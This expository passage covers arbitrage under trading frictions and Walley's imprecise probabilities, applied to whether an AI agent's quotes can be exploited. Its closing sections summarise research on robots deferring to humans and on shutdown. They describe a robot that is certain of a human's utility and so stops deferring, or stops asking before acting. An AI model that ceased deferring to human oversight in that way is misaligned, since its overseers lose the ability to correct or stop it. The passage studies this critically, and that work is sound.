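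*Finance Without Probabilistic Prior Assumptions* (2011) uses no probabilities from the start. Superhedging is again a linear program, and the cost of the cheapest superhedge again equals the least upper bound on the claim's arbitrage-free prices. With infinitely many outcomes, though, moving from the program to its dual requires extra technical conditions.

Zhang extends the theorem to several dates, provided every risky asset has a gap between its bid and ask prices at every date. Ortu had already proved a version for several dates in which assets pay out at the end without cost, and that version doesn't need this condition.

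## What fixed fees, short-selling limits and frequent trading change

A bid-ask spread costs a trader in proportion to the amount traded. A broker may instead charge the same fee for every order, or traders may be unable to sell what they do not own. The type of friction affects which inconsistencies traders can exploit. Spreads also matter far more when traders can adjust their holdings as often as they like.

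### Fixed fees

*Arbitrage and viability in securities markets with fixed trading costs* (Jouini, Kallal and Napp, 2001) defines a trading cost as fixed if it has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the size of the trade. Examples include brokerage fees, a tax on entering a foreign market, the expense of setting up an office, and the opportunity cost of looking at a market. For someone who wants to exploit an AI agent, the effort of discovering its prices would be a fixed cost.

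Their example has cash and one security, which costs 1 today and will be worth either 1 or 2 tomorrow. Without fees, a trader who borrows 1 and buys the security cannot lose and may gain 1. A fixed fee of 0.05 per order removes this arbitrage, because the trader loses 0.05 if the security stays at 1, however many units they buy.

Now suppose the security costs 0.99. Each unit gains at least 0.01, so six units gain at least 0.06, which more than covers the fee. A fee of 5 would require more than 500 units, but a large enough order can cover any fixed fee.

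Jouini and colleagues prove that this holds in general. A market with fixed fees has an arbitrage if and only if the same market without fees offers a gain of at least some ε > 0 in every outcome. For a single period, the proof is short:

- If a trade never loses money after a fee of c, it must gain at least c in every outcome before the fee.
- If a trade gains at least ε in every outcome before fees, and fees never exceed C, then the same trade at more than C/ε times the size gains money in every outcome after fees.

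The matching condition on probabilities is also weaker than in the frictionless theorem. Some distribution must still make each asset's price equal to its expected payoff, but that distribution may assign zero probability to outcomes that are possible. In the example, the price of 1 fits a distribution under which the security is certain to stay at 1.

With finitely many outcomes and one trading period, this is de Finetti's condition, which also excludes only sure gains. So a fixed fee removes the difference between his condition and the stricter one used in finance. For the share that will be worth 12 or 9, a fixed fee eliminates the arbitrage at a price of 9.00 but not the sure gain at 8.50.

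An exploiter's profit can therefore depend on whether it pays per ticket or per order. In the three-bet example against de Finetti's bookmaker, a fee of 0.04 per ticket turned a gain of 0.10 into a loss, and would do so however many of each ticket the trader ordered. If the fee is 0.04 per order, a trader who orders two of each ticket gains 0.20, pays 0.12 in fees on the three orders and keeps 0.08.

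A fixed fee does not protect an agent that accepts bets of any size if its prices violate the rules of probability. It does protect an agent that gives away tickets on an event it wrongly considers impossible. Anyone could collect these tickets at no risk if there were no fee, but a collector who has to pay one may receive nothing in return. If the agent limits the size of its bets, or the exploiter has little capital, a fee can also prevent exploitation of some incoherent prices.

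Jouini and colleagues also describe the possible prices of claims that traders could replicate if there were no fees. Each price is the claim's expected payoff plus an amount that becomes negligible per unit as the order grows. An agent could therefore price small orders erratically, as long as its unit prices for large orders approach expected values.

#### Several dates, and fees combined with spreads

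With several trading dates, the theorem requires a suitable distribution for every date and every event that may have happened by then. Suppose the security costs 1 today and will cost 1 or 2 tomorrow. If it costs 1 tomorrow, it stays at 1. If it costs 2, it will be worth 3 or 4 the day after. Today's price fits a distribution that gives zero probability to the rise, and no strategy gains in every outcome. But a trader can wait without paying a fee and, only if the price reaches 2, buy enough for the profit to exceed the fee. This strategy never loses and sometimes gains. So an agent that trades over time must have coherent prices even in situations to which it gave zero probability.

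Brown and Zastawniak (2019), in *Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing under fixed and proportional transaction costs*, study a market with one share, finitely many outcomes, and both fixed and proportional costs. They prove that there is no arbitrage if and only if some shadow price inside the bid-ask spread is a martingale under probabilities chosen separately for each step, some of which may be zero. The usual proof by separating hyperplanes fails because an order half the size still incurs the whole fixed fee, so Brown and Zastawniak construct the shadow price directly, working backwards from the last date.

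Their condition does not include the size of the fee. In the earlier example, a share's middle price rises from 100 to 102 over two days, and a half-spread of 0.6 leaves a gain of 0.80 per share. If each order also has a fixed fee of 10, buying and later selling costs 20 in fees, and trading 26 shares is enough to make a profit.

### When nobody can sell short

Traders may be unable to sell short because of regulation, borrowing costs or margin requirements, or because no one will lend them the asset. Zhang proves a version of the one-period theorem for this case, following 1995 work by Jouini and Kallal. There is no arbitrage if and only if we can choose a shadow price inside the spread, and a positive probability for every outcome, so that the shadow price today is at least as high as its expected value tomorrow. A process that is never expected to rise is called a supermartingale.

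The equality becomes an inequality because traders can still profit by buying when a price is too low, but can no longer profit by selling short when it is too high.

The table compares the two frictions for a share that trades at a single price today and will be worth 120 or 90 tomorrow.

| Price today | Trade | No friction | Fixed fee | No short selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | Buy | Sure gain | Sure gain if the order is large | Sure gain |
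| 90 | Buy | Arbitrage | None | Arbitrage |
| 120 | Sell short | Arbitrage | None | None |
| 125 | Sell short | Sure gain | Sure gain if the order is large | None |

Everyone can see that the share is overpriced at 125. Its owners would do better to sell it, but nobody else can profit from the mistake, so the price can persist.

Underpricing remains exploitable under a ban on short selling, even when it only appears in a combination of assets. Zhang's pair of assets, which cost 0.50 each and together always pay 1.30, still gives a sure gain of 0.30 because the trader only has to buy. If each asset instead had a bid of 0.70 and an ask of 0.75, a trader could make a sure gain of 0.10 by selling the pair short for 1.40 and buying it back for 1.30, but the ban would prevent that trade.

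Zhang uses the same pair to show that justifying each price separately isn't enough to rule out arbitrage. Someone certain of the second outcome would consider the first asset overpriced at 0.50, since it will be worth 0.1. Someone certain of the first outcome would think the same of the second asset. Each price is at least the expected payoff under one of these beliefs, yet the two together allow arbitrage. There is no arbitrage if each price is at least the asset's expected payoff under every belief in the family and every outcome is possible under at least one of those beliefs.

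Without short selling, an agent's prices for a complete set of exclusive outcomes can safely add up to more than 1 but not to less. To exploit the person who pays 0.60 for a ticket on heads and 0.70 for one on tails, a trader who owns neither ticket must issue both, promising to pay 1 on whichever wins. This is a short position, and a trader who cannot take one cannot profit. An agent that sells the two tickets for 0.30 and 0.60 has no such protection, since anyone can buy both for 0.90 and collect 1. The protection also fails against an exploiter who already owns what the agent overpays for. For example, a trader with a stock of pizza can work a money pump without borrowing any.

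### Arbitrage that needs continuous trading

Many models in finance let traders act at every instant. Their share prices usually follow some form of Brownian motion, a continuous random path in which each move is independent of earlier ones. Fractional Brownian motion adds memory. It has a parameter H between 0 and 1, and the correlation between moves over two successive periods of equal length is

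2^(2H − 1) − 1.

This is zero at H = 0.5, where the process is ordinary Brownian motion. At H = 0.7 it is about 0.32, so rises tend to follow rises. Schachermayer recounts in *The Asymptotic Theory of Transaction Costs* that Benoit Mandelbrot championed fractional Brownian motion more than fifty years ago as a more realistic description of financial data.

Without trading costs, however, the memory allows arbitrage whenever H differs from 0.5. The arbitrage strategies can depend on very rapid trading. Sottinen and Viitasaari (2018) note that the models they study may allow arbitrage through continuous trading but not through trading at separate dates, even when trading is free.

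*No Arbitrage Under Transaction Costs, with Fractional Brownian Motion and Beyond* (Guasoni, 2006) proves that proportional costs of any positive size eliminate these arbitrages. The result holds if the price may move arbitrarily little over arbitrarily long periods. A trader who buys a share and pays the spread might then never recover that cost, because the price might stay too close to its current level until the end. Further trades would add to the loss, so every strategy that trades at all might lose money. *The fundamental theorem of asset pricing with and without transaction costs* (Kühn, 2023) calls this property of prices "stickiness" and points out that it is far from necessary for the absence of arbitrage.

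*Consistent price systems and face-lifting pricing under transaction costs* (Guasoni, Rásonyi and Schachermayer, 2008) assumes a stronger condition, called conditional full support. At any time, whatever has happened so far, the price must have a positive probability of staying arbitrarily close to any continuous positive path that starts at its current level. The paper shows that a suitable shadow price then exists for every positive trading cost, however small.

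For one share, their construction records the price only when it has risen or fallen by a factor of 1 + ε since the last record. The result is a random walk that goes up, goes down or "retires", meaning that no further move of that size occurs before the end. Under the assumption, all three outcomes always have positive probability. The walk becomes a martingale if a step down gets 1 + ε times the probability of a step up, and the probability of retirement can be set almost freely. Between records, the shadow price is the walk's expected final value. It never differs from the actual price by more than a factor of (1 + ε)³, so a small enough ε keeps it within any given spread.

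The same paper shows that even a price with a smooth path can satisfy the assumption. Without trading costs, a trader could easily exploit such a price by seeing which way it was heading and buying or selling accordingly. Costs can prevent this, because the price may turn before it has moved far enough to cover them.

A move that is certain to be large enough still gives a profit. In a second paper, Guasoni, Rásonyi and Schachermayer (2008), in *The fundamental theorem of asset pricing for continuous processes*, call it an "obvious arbitrage" if, in some possible situation, the price is sure to rise or fall later by at least a factor of 1 + α. If each trade costs a proportion ε of the price, someone who buys at S(1 + ε) and sells at S(1 + α)(1 − ε) makes a profit whenever

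ε < α / (2 + α).

For a guaranteed rise of 2%, the cost of each trade must be below about 0.99%.

If an agent's quotes follow trends that may stop at any moment, an exploiter who pays any trading cost, however small, cannot be sure of a profit. But if the quotes are certain to rise by 2% before some deadline, the exploiter can be sure of a profit unless each trade costs about 1% or more.

### Why tiny costs have large effects

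Small costs change the superhedging price even more. In the Black–Scholes model, the standard model of option pricing, the share price follows a version of ordinary Brownian motion. Without trading costs, a trader can replicate a call exactly by continuously adjusting a holding of shares, so the call has a single price. That price is 7.97 for a one-year call if the share price and strike are both 100, volatility is 20% and the interest rate is zero.

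A bid-ask spread makes continuous adjustment infinitely expensive. If a trader adjusts n times a year, the typical price move between adjustments is proportional to 1/√n, and so is the trade it requires. Total trading over the year is therefore proportional to √n. Going from 100 adjustments a year to 10,000 multiplies the cost by ten.

Buying and holding a share, as in Jouini's example, always superhedges a call. Soner, Shreve and Cvitanic (1995), in *There is no Nontrivial Hedging Portfolio for Option Pricing with Transaction Costs*, proved that this is the cheapest superhedge in the Black–Scholes model with proportional costs. In the example, the minimum cost of guaranteeing the call's payoff rises from 7.97 without trading costs to about 100 with them, even if the spread is a tiny fraction of a penny.

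The first of the two 2008 papers generalises this result to prices with conditional full support. As costs shrink towards zero, the superhedging price of a claim approaches the concave envelope of its payoff, which is the lowest curve that lies on or above the payoff and never bends upwards. For a call, the envelope is the share price, and for a put with a strike of 100, it is a constant 100. Applying the theorem to the seller's side gives a lower limit of 0 for the put when the share costs 100. The put's payoff is always between 0 and 100, so dynamic hedging gives no tighter limits than the terms of the contract.

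Guasoni and colleagues attribute the jump to the different properties of prices that each theory depends on. Hedging without trading costs relies on fine properties of the price path, such as the sum of the squares of its tiny moves. These properties are hard to test, and measurement error smaller than the spread can hide them. With costs, a trader cannot profit from moves smaller than the spread, so only coarse properties matter, such as which paths are possible.

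Fixed fees have the same effect. Bank and Dolinsky (2016), in *Super-Replication with Fixed Transaction Costs*, prove that buying and holding is again the cheapest superhedge for any payoff that is a convex function of the final share price, including calls and puts. For a call, suppose the hedger starts with less than the price of a share:

- If the hedger stops adjusting, the price may soar or collapse until the holding no longer covers the call.
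- If the hedger does adjust, the price may have moved so little that the gain since the last trade covers at most half the fee.
- This can happen again and again with positive probability, so the possible losses exceed any credit limit.

Scaling up the trade cannot help here, because the number of fees has no limit. Jouini and colleagues had to rule out unlimited fees when they extended their theorem from arbitrages to sequences of trades that approach an arbitrage. They either assumed a cap on total fees or let the trades grow in scale along the sequence.

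These results assume that traders can act at any time, insist on covering the claim in every possible outcome, and hedge only with the share and cash. They also depend on how the price can move. Levental and Skorohod, in *On the possibility of hedging options*, find that an option the holder can exercise at any time has only the trivial hedge if the price fluctuates with positive probability. For an option the holder can exercise only at the end, the price must also have a positive probability of remaining stable.

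The number of trading dates also matters. In the earlier example of a call on a share worth 120 or 90 tomorrow, traders act only once before the payoff, and reducing the spread on the share from 2 to 0.2 narrows the call's price range from 1.33 to 0.13. Bank and Dolinsky find that, as the time between trades shrinks to zero, the superhedging price of a convex payoff approaches a non-trivial limit only if the fee shrinks in proportion.

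An agent that prices options would therefore have great but not unlimited freedom in its quotes if it only had to avoid giving others a sure profit. Trading costs weaken the constraints that depend on frequent trading, but not those that a trader can enforce by trading once. Suppose the agent buys calls at 50 and sells puts at 1, both with a strike of 100, while the share costs 100. An exploiter sells it a call, buys a put from it and buys a share, for a net outlay of 51. Together these pay 100 whatever the share price does. The exploiter gains 49 from three trades and never has to adjust the holding, so a small spread wouldn't protect the agent.

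### Traders who accept some risk

Few traders insist on covering every conceivable outcome. In an earlier example, adding 80 as a possible final price for the share raised the upper limit on the call's price from 7.33 to 10.50, however unlikely the fall to 80 was. Suppose an agent offers to buy the call for 8. A trader who sells the call and buys the old hedge makes 0.67 if the share ends at 120 or 90, and loses 6.00 if it ends at 80. The possible loss means this is not an arbitrage, but a trader who thinks the fall has a 1% chance may still accept the offer, because the average gain is 0.60.

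The same approach works in continuous time. *Approximate hedging problem with transaction costs in stochastic volatility markets* (2015) shows that a seller can charge less than the buy-and-hold price if the hedge only has to cover the payoff with a given probability.

A "good deal" is economists' term for a costless trade with a sufficiently attractive balance of risk and reward. If traders take all good deals as well as all arbitrages, the range of prices that can last narrows. In 2000, John Cochrane and Jesús Saá-Requejo set the threshold for a good deal using the Sharpe ratio, which is a trade's expected excess return divided by the standard deviation of that return. Antonio Bernardo and Olivier Ledoit, also in 2000, used the ratio of expected gains to expected losses. In the example, the seller's expected gain is 0.66 and the expected loss is 0.06, so this ratio is 11.

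Arduca and Munari (2022), in *Fundamental theorem of asset pricing with acceptable risk in markets with frictions*, put such rules into one framework, in which a trader specifies which hedging errors are acceptable. A trader who accepts no shortfall gets the superhedging price, and the price range narrows as the trader accepts more. The framework also covers limits on holdings and unit costs that rise with order size.

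When unit costs rise, a deal that is good for ten units may be bad for a thousand. Arduca and Munari therefore focus on scalable good deals, which remain good at any size. Under some technical assumptions, they prove that no scalable good deals exist if and only if there is a pricing rule that fits the quotes, suitably adjusted for rising costs, and assigns a positive price to every nonzero acceptable payoff. An agent whose quotes get worse as orders grow could satisfy this condition and still offer small good deals.

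A trader who accepts risk can also profit from trends again. With H = 0.7, a 5% rise in one month implies an average rise of about 1.6% in the next, judging by the first month alone. If buying and selling costs 0.2% in total, the trader expects to keep about 1.4%, though any single trade may lose money.

Schachermayer concludes that superhedging yields nothing useful in models of this kind, and turns to how an investor balances risk and return, where small costs have small effects. In the Black–Scholes model without costs, an investor with logarithmic utility keeps a constant fraction of wealth in shares. With costs, the investor lets the fraction drift within a band and trades only at its edges. As the cost falls to zero, the band shrinks to the original fraction.

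These narrower ranges depend on the exploiter's own probabilities and appetite for risk, so no single range applies to every exploiter. Repeating a trade can make the risk very small if the outcomes are independent. An exploiter who could make a thousand such trades against the agent's bid of 8 would gain 600 on average, with a standard deviation of about 21. But if all thousand trades depended on the same share, a single fall to 80 would cost the exploiter 6,000.

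## Agents that quote a buying price and a selling price

An AI agent's willingness to trade can take the form of a buying price and a selling price, like those the dealers quoted in the markets described so far. Suppose an agent will pay at most 0.30 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow, and will sell such a ticket for no less than 0.50. Its buying price is 0.30 and its selling price is 0.50. To a trader facing the agent, these are a bid and an ask.

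De Finetti's theory doesn't allow for this agent, which will neither buy nor sell at 0.40. De Cooman, Quaeghebeur and Miranda (2009), in *Exchangeable lower previsions*, point out that a single fair price assumes the agent would choose either to buy or to sell at almost every price. The statistician Peter Walley developed a theory of probability that does allow for such agents. It has two standards of consistency, and the threat of exploitation supports only the weaker one.

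### Two standards of consistency

A gamble f pays f(ω) if outcome ω occurs. Walley calls the agent's buying price for f its lower prevision, L(f), and its selling price the upper prevision. Selling f at some price has the same payoffs as buying −f at minus that price, so the selling price is −L(−f), and any rule about buying prices also covers selling prices. Strictly, both prices are limits. The agent will buy f at any price below L(f) and may or may not buy at L(f) itself, though in the examples below it does.

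In *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, Miranda derives Walley's conditions from three assumptions. The agent refuses any transaction that loses in every outcome. If it accepts a transaction, it also accepts any other that pays more in every outcome. And it accepts any combination of acceptable transactions, at any scale.

The agent avoids sure loss if no combination of its acceptable purchases loses in every outcome. With finitely many outcomes, this means that

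max over ω of Σ sᵢ · [fᵢ(ω) − L(fᵢ)] ≥ 0

for all gambles fᵢ and all amounts sᵢ ≥ 0. Miranda's example is a game-show contestant, Jack, who draws a ball from an urn without knowing how many balls of each colour it contains. The host offers him two prizes that depend on the colour.

| Prize in euros | Green | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize A | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Prize B | 0 | 5,000 | 9,000 |
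| Both | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 |

If Jack pays 5,000 for A and 5,500 for B, he spends 10,500 and gets back 10,000 at most.

Suppose he changes his prices for B, so that he will pay at most 4,000 for it and sell it for no less than 6,000. No combination of these trades guarantees a loss, but his prices are still inconsistent. If he buys A for 5,000, he gains 5,000 on green, breaks even on red and loses 5,000 on black. If he sold B for 5,000, he would gain 5,000 on green, break even on red and lose only 4,000 on black. Selling B is never worse than buying A and is better on black, yet he is willing to buy A and refuses to sell B at that price.

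Walley coherence excludes such cases. It requires each price to be as tight as the other prices imply:

max over ω of { Σ sᵢ · [fᵢ(ω) − L(fᵢ)] − s₀ · [f₀(ω) − L(f₀)] } ≥ 0

for all gambles and all non-negative amounts. Pelessoni and Vicig, in *Convex Imprecise Previsions*, explain the extra term as a bet against a gamble. Avoiding sure loss considers only bets in favour, and Walley coherence adds at most one bet against. Allowing any number of bets against gives de Finetti's single prices. Pelessoni and Vicig consider avoiding sure loss too weak in many respects. An agent satisfies it even if it will pay no more than 0.50 for a ticket that is certain to pay 1.

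An agent that has priced some gambles can work out what those prices imply for others. Its natural extension N(f) is the highest buying price for f that follows from the prices it has already set:

N(f) = max over sᵢ ≥ 0 of min over ω of { f(ω) − Σ sᵢ · [fᵢ(ω) − L(fᵢ)] }.

Suppose Jack will pay 5,000 for A and 4,000 for B, and the host offers him a new prize worth 2,000 on green, 3,000 on red and 4,000 on black. This prize always pays at least as much as 2,000 in cash plus a fifth of B. Jack would pay 800 for a fifth of B, so he should be willing to pay at least 2,800 for the new prize. No combination of his prices gives a higher minimum.

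If an agent's prices avoid sure loss but aren't coherent, the natural extension makes them coherent while adding as little as possible. For example, it lowers Jack's selling price for B from 6,000 to 5,000. If the prices allow a sure loss, the natural extension formula gives an infinite price for every gamble, so Miranda advises checking for sure loss first.

### The trader's side

A trader can treat the agent as a small market, with its buying prices as bids and its selling prices as asks. A sure loss for the agent is then a sure gain for the trader. By the one-period duality argument, the agent avoids sure loss if and only if at least one pricing measure values everything the agent quotes at no less than its buying price and no more than its selling price.

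The lower envelope theorem characterizes Walley coherence in terms of probabilities. An agent's prices are coherent if and only if there is a set of probability distributions over which each buying price is the gamble's lowest expected value and each selling price is its highest. Arbitrage theory with trading costs has the same formulas for subhedging and superhedging prices, respectively.

| Walley's theory | A market consisting of the agent's quotes |
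|---|---|
| Buying price (lower prevision) | Bid |
| Selling price (upper prevision) | Ask |
| Avoiding sure loss | No trader has a sure gain |
| Selling price implied by the natural extension | Superhedging price |
| Walley coherence | No ask is above the superhedging price, and no bid is below the matching lower bound |

Jack's case shows why an ask above the superhedging price is harmless. An alert trader who wants prize B never pays his ask of 6,000, because 5,000 is enough. The trader puts up 5,000, sells Jack a claim to prize A for another 5,000, and holds the 10,000 in cash. After paying Jack what A is worth, the trader has 0, 5,000 or 10,000, which in each case is at least what B pays.

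Like Walley coherence, the no-arbitrage condition in finance is stronger than avoiding sure loss, but neither condition implies the other. An agent that gives away tickets on an event it wrongly considers impossible offers an arbitrage, but can be coherent in Walley's sense. Other agents offer no arbitrage but are not coherent.

### An agent that bets on rain

Suppose the agent that buys rain tickets at 0.30 and sells them at 0.50 quotes the same two prices for a ticket that pays 1 if it does not rain. The quotes for rain fit any probability of rain from 0.30 to 0.50, and the quotes for no rain fit any probability of rain from 0.50 to 0.70. Only 0.50 fits both, but one fitting probability is enough for the agent to avoid sure loss. The agent also offers no arbitrage, because at 0.50 both outcomes have positive probability.

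Checking the trades directly gives the same answer. A trader who buys both tickets from the agent pays 1.00 and collects 1, so they break even. A trader who sells both tickets to the agent receives 0.60 and owes 1, so they lose 0.40. A trader who buys a ticket and sells it back loses 0.20.

The prices are still incoherent, as the agent's own profits show.

| Agent's trade | Profit if it rains | Profit if it stays dry | Does the agent accept? |
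|---|---|---|---|
| Sell "no rain" at 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | Yes |
| Buy "rain" at 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | No |
| Buy "rain" at 0.30 | +0.70 | −0.30 | Yes |

Selling "no rain" at 0.50 has the same payoff as buying "rain" at 0.50, which the agent refuses to do directly. The natural extension of its prices would raise both buying prices to 0.50 and remove the spread.

Nobody can make a sure profit from these prices. Someone who wants to bet against rain could sell the agent a rain ticket for 0.30, but would do better to buy a no-rain ticket from it for 0.50. The low bid costs the agent nothing, and earns it an extra 0.20 from any customer who doesn't compare the two trades. The threat of exploitation therefore forces an agent to avoid sure loss, but not to be Walley coherent. Any cut to this agent's selling prices would expose it to a sure loss, though. If it cut both to 0.49, a trader could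 buy the pair for 0.98 and collect 1.

The agent can still waste an opportunity. Suppose one person offers to sell it a rain ticket for 0.40 while another offers to buy a no-rain ticket from it for 0.50. Its quotes lead it to reject the first offer and accept the second. Doing the opposite would have left it 0.10 better off than this, whether or not it rained. Nau sums up economic rationality, as it applies to money, as "don't throw it away or allow your pocket to be picked". No one can exploit this agent, but it may throw money away if it meets such a pair of offers. An argument from dominated strategies can therefore apply to agents that an argument from exploitation doesn't, provided they meet such offers and don't compare them.

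Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, describes coherence as "a normative requirement of consistency", so his own reason for demanding it doesn't depend on losses. Miranda explains that an incoherent agent already accepts trades that together amount to buying a gamble for more than the highest price it claims it would pay. Its stated limit is therefore wrong by its own standards. The agent is inconsistent in much the same way as a person who accepts the premises of an argument but denies what follows from them.

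This reasoning depends on the assumption that acceptable trades remain acceptable at any scale and in any combination. An agent might pay 0.30 for one rain ticket but only 2.50 for ten, because it dislikes large risks or would struggle to resell them. Walley coherence requires it to pay 3.00 for ten. Pelessoni and Vicig study a class of prices, which they call centered convex, that allows such discounts and still avoids sure loss. They suggest using these prices to measure financial risk. For an agent with limited resources, paying less per ticket on large orders seems more prudent than inconsistent.

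### Three sources of a spread

Suppose the agent quotes 0.30 to 0.50 for rain and 0.50 to 0.70 for no rain. These quotes are coherent, and they have at least three different explanations.

An agent with one exact probability may still quote two prices because it faces trading costs. If it thinks rain has a 40% chance and each trade costs it 0.10, it gains on average only by buying below 0.30 or selling above 0.50. Trading costs can even justify the incoherent quotes in the previous example. If an agent thinks rain has a 50% chance and pays a fee of 0.20 when it buys a ticket but nothing when it sells one, it should quote 0.30 to 0.50 for both tickets. Buying "rain" at 0.50 has the same payoffs as selling "no rain" at 0.50 before fees, but only the purchase incurs the fee, so the agent is right to treat them differently.

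The agent may instead be protecting itself against people who know more than it does. The economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom showed that the presence of better-informed traders can by itself create a spread, as Molitor (2021) explains in *Arbitrage theory in models with transaction costs beyond efficient friction*. Dealers lose money to these traders and widen their spreads to recover the losses from everyone else.

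A simple case of this kind produces the same quotes for rain. Suppose the agent puts the chance of rain at 39.6%. About 21% of its customers already know whether it will rain, and the rest buy or sell rain tickets at random. If rain is coming, 60.4% of customers will want to buy, because all the informed ones do and so do half of the others. If it will stay dry, only 39.6% will. The probability of rain, given that a customer wants to buy, is then

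(0.396 × 0.604) / (0.396 × 0.604 + 0.604 × 0.396) = 0.50.

The same calculation for a customer who wants to sell gives 0.30. An agent that sells at 0.50 and buys at 0.30 therefore breaks even on average. The agent has an exact probability and pays no fees, but it still needs a spread because a customer's wish to buy or sell is evidence about the weather.

The agent may instead be undecided, with evidence that supports any probability from 0.30 to 0.50 and no view about which is right. Miranda separates two forms of this. Under indeterminacy, the agent cannot say which of two bets it prefers, perhaps because its information is scarce or conflicting. Under what Miranda calls incompleteness, the agent cannot work out its exact probability because its introspection or computing power is limited. A cautious agent that has an exact probability but knows only that it lies between 0.30 and 0.50 will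 give the same quotes as an agent that has no exact probability.

A trader who offers 0.40 for a rain ticket gets the same refusal in all these cases. The lower envelope theorem doesn't help distinguish them, because it gives a set of probabilities for any coherent quotes, whatever produced them. The conditions for avoiding exploitation also depend only on the quotes. So trading for years without a sure loss doesn't show whether an AI agent has one probability for each event.

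We could learn more about why an agent quotes a spread by changing the conditions it trades under. If the spread covers fees, abolishing them should narrow it. If the spread protects the agent from customers with inside knowledge, restricting trade to customers without such knowledge should narrow it. If the agent is undecided, neither change gives it a reason to alter its quotes.

Even a full list of ticket prices can omit part of what an undecided agent believes. Walley's example is a football fan who judges that the home team is no more likely to win than not, at least as likely to win as to draw, and at least as likely to draw as to lose. These judgements imply the following prices:

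| Ticket on | Buying price | Selling price |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Draw | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Loss | 0 | 1/3 |

The fan thinks a win is at least as likely as a draw, so the fan values a gamble that gains 1 on a win and loses 1 on a draw at 0 or more. Someone who saw only the ticket prices could not infer this, because the prices also fit a one-third chance of a win and a one-half chance of a draw, which would make the gamble worth −1/6. If the fan had exact probabilities, the ticket prices would determine the expected value of every gamble.

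### Gaps in values as well as beliefs

Walley's agent is unsure about probabilities but measures every payoff on one fixed scale. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, allows both probabilities and utilities to be imprecise. The options are lotteries. A lottery X gives the agent prize c with probability X(s, c) if the world turns out to be in state s. Nau keeps transitivity, independence and continuity, assumes that there is a best and a worst prize, and drops completeness. The agent then likes X at least as much as Y if and only if

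Σ X(s, c) · v(s, c) ≥ Σ Y(s, c) · v(s, c) for every v in V,

where V is a closed convex set of functions and v(s, c) is the value, weighted by the probability of s, of receiving c in state s.

For an ordinary expected utility maximiser, V contains a single function of the form v(s, c) = p(s) · u(c), the product of a probability and a utility, which Nau calls a probability/utility pair. The standard axioms guarantee that form by requiring the agent's ranking of prizes to be the same in every state. Without completeness, this requirement guarantees only that V contains at least one such pair. The other functions in V may mix beliefs and values in ways that no single pair can reproduce. Nau therefore strengthens the requirement and proves that the agent then likes X at least as much as Y exactly when X has at least as high an expected utility as Y under every pair in a certain set.

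Nau borrows an example from Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane in which an agent has two pairs, each made up of a probability distribution and a utility function. The worst prize has utility 0 and the best has utility 1.

| | Probability of state 1 | Utility of the middle prize |
|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pair B | 0.3 | 0.4 |

An agent is choosing between the middle prize and a 25% chance of the best one. The gamble ranks higher under pair A and the prize ranks higher under pair B, so the agent has no preference between them. It still has no preference if the chance rises to 26%.

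It matters which probability goes with which utility. Consider a ticket that wins the best prize in state 1. Under pair A, the ticket and the middle prize are both worth 0.1. Under pair B, the ticket is worth 0.3 and the middle prize 0.4. The agent therefore likes the middle prize at least as much as the ticket. The two ranges alone, 0.1 to 0.3 for the probability and 0.1 to 0.4 for the utility, would not be enough to show this, because a probability of 0.3 might have gone with a utility of 0.1.

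Nau gives several reasons why completeness may be inappropriate. An observer may have only partial information about someone's preferences, a person may have limited powers of discrimination, and a group of decision makers may disagree. An AI system that acts for many users would constantly face disagreement among them.

The prices an agent accepts need not match its beliefs, as the recession tickets showed, and without completeness its choices need not reveal its preferences either. Nau holds that an agent should choose a preferred option where there is one, but that the option it chooses need not be one it prefers. (Whether it can then choose badly over a series of trades is a separate question.)

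### The case for AI systems with incomplete preferences

Arguments about exploitation concern whether an AI system can have gaps in its preferences without being exploited. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a safe AI system needs such gaps. They study a game in which a robot tries to maximise a human's utility, which it has to learn from the human's choices. When the robot thinks of a new action, it can carry it out, do nothing, or defer to the human, who either allows the action or switches the robot off.

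They first assume that the human has complete preferences, and prove the following results.

| | Robot is certain of the human's utility | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human never chooses wrongly | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Human sometimes chooses wrongly | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the case |

A robot that is certain of what the human wants has nothing to learn by asking, and a human who makes mistakes might give the wrong answer. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that relied on a single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred to the human.

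Incomplete preferences matter because they can make a rational human look mistaken. Suppose someone judges an AI model's answers on clarity and accuracy. One answer scores 8 for clarity and 4 for accuracy, and another scores 5 and 7. She can't rank them, but the form requires her to choose. If she happens to give clarity a weight of 0.55 and accuracy 0.45, the clearer answer wins by 6.2 to 5.9. If she swaps those weights on another day, the more accurate one wins by 6.1 to 5.8.

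Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot that assumes a single utility will mistake a person who chooses in this way for someone with fixed preferences who makes random errors. If the robot is certain of that utility, it will stop deferring to the person, even though the person has made no error. They point out that developers usually align language models with data from forced choices like these, and they call this procedure "flawed from the start".

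One remedy is to let people report that two options are incomparable, and to have the robot learn several utilities at once. The robot's preferences then have gaps too, because it can rank two actions only when one dominates the other. With this change, deferring to a rational human is never dominated, whether or not the robot is certain.

The word "requires" in the title seems too strong for this part of the argument. Forced choices guarantee the bad outcome only if the robot is also certain of the human's utility. A robot with complete preferences may still defer if it is uncertain. Incomplete preferences also don't help with humans who do make mistakes, because a robot that is certain of their utilities still finds deferring dominated. The results do support the claim that forced choices discard information a robot could use to decide when to ask.

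Benavoli and colleagues also add a charge for communication, which works much like a trading cost, to the version with complete preferences. With this charge, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a human who never errs. An uncertain robot defers to such a human only if the expected benefit exceeds the charge.

For shutdown instructions, Benavoli and colleagues propose a different departure from expected utility: a lexicographic utility, in which the robot compares actions on obedience first and considers its task only to break ties. A finite bonus for obeying wouldn't always be enough, because the gains from enough tasks could outweigh it. With an infinite bonus, all obedient actions would have the same infinite value, so the robot couldn't choose among them. Lexicographic preferences are "non-Archimedean", meaning no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another, and they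 violate the continuity axiom.

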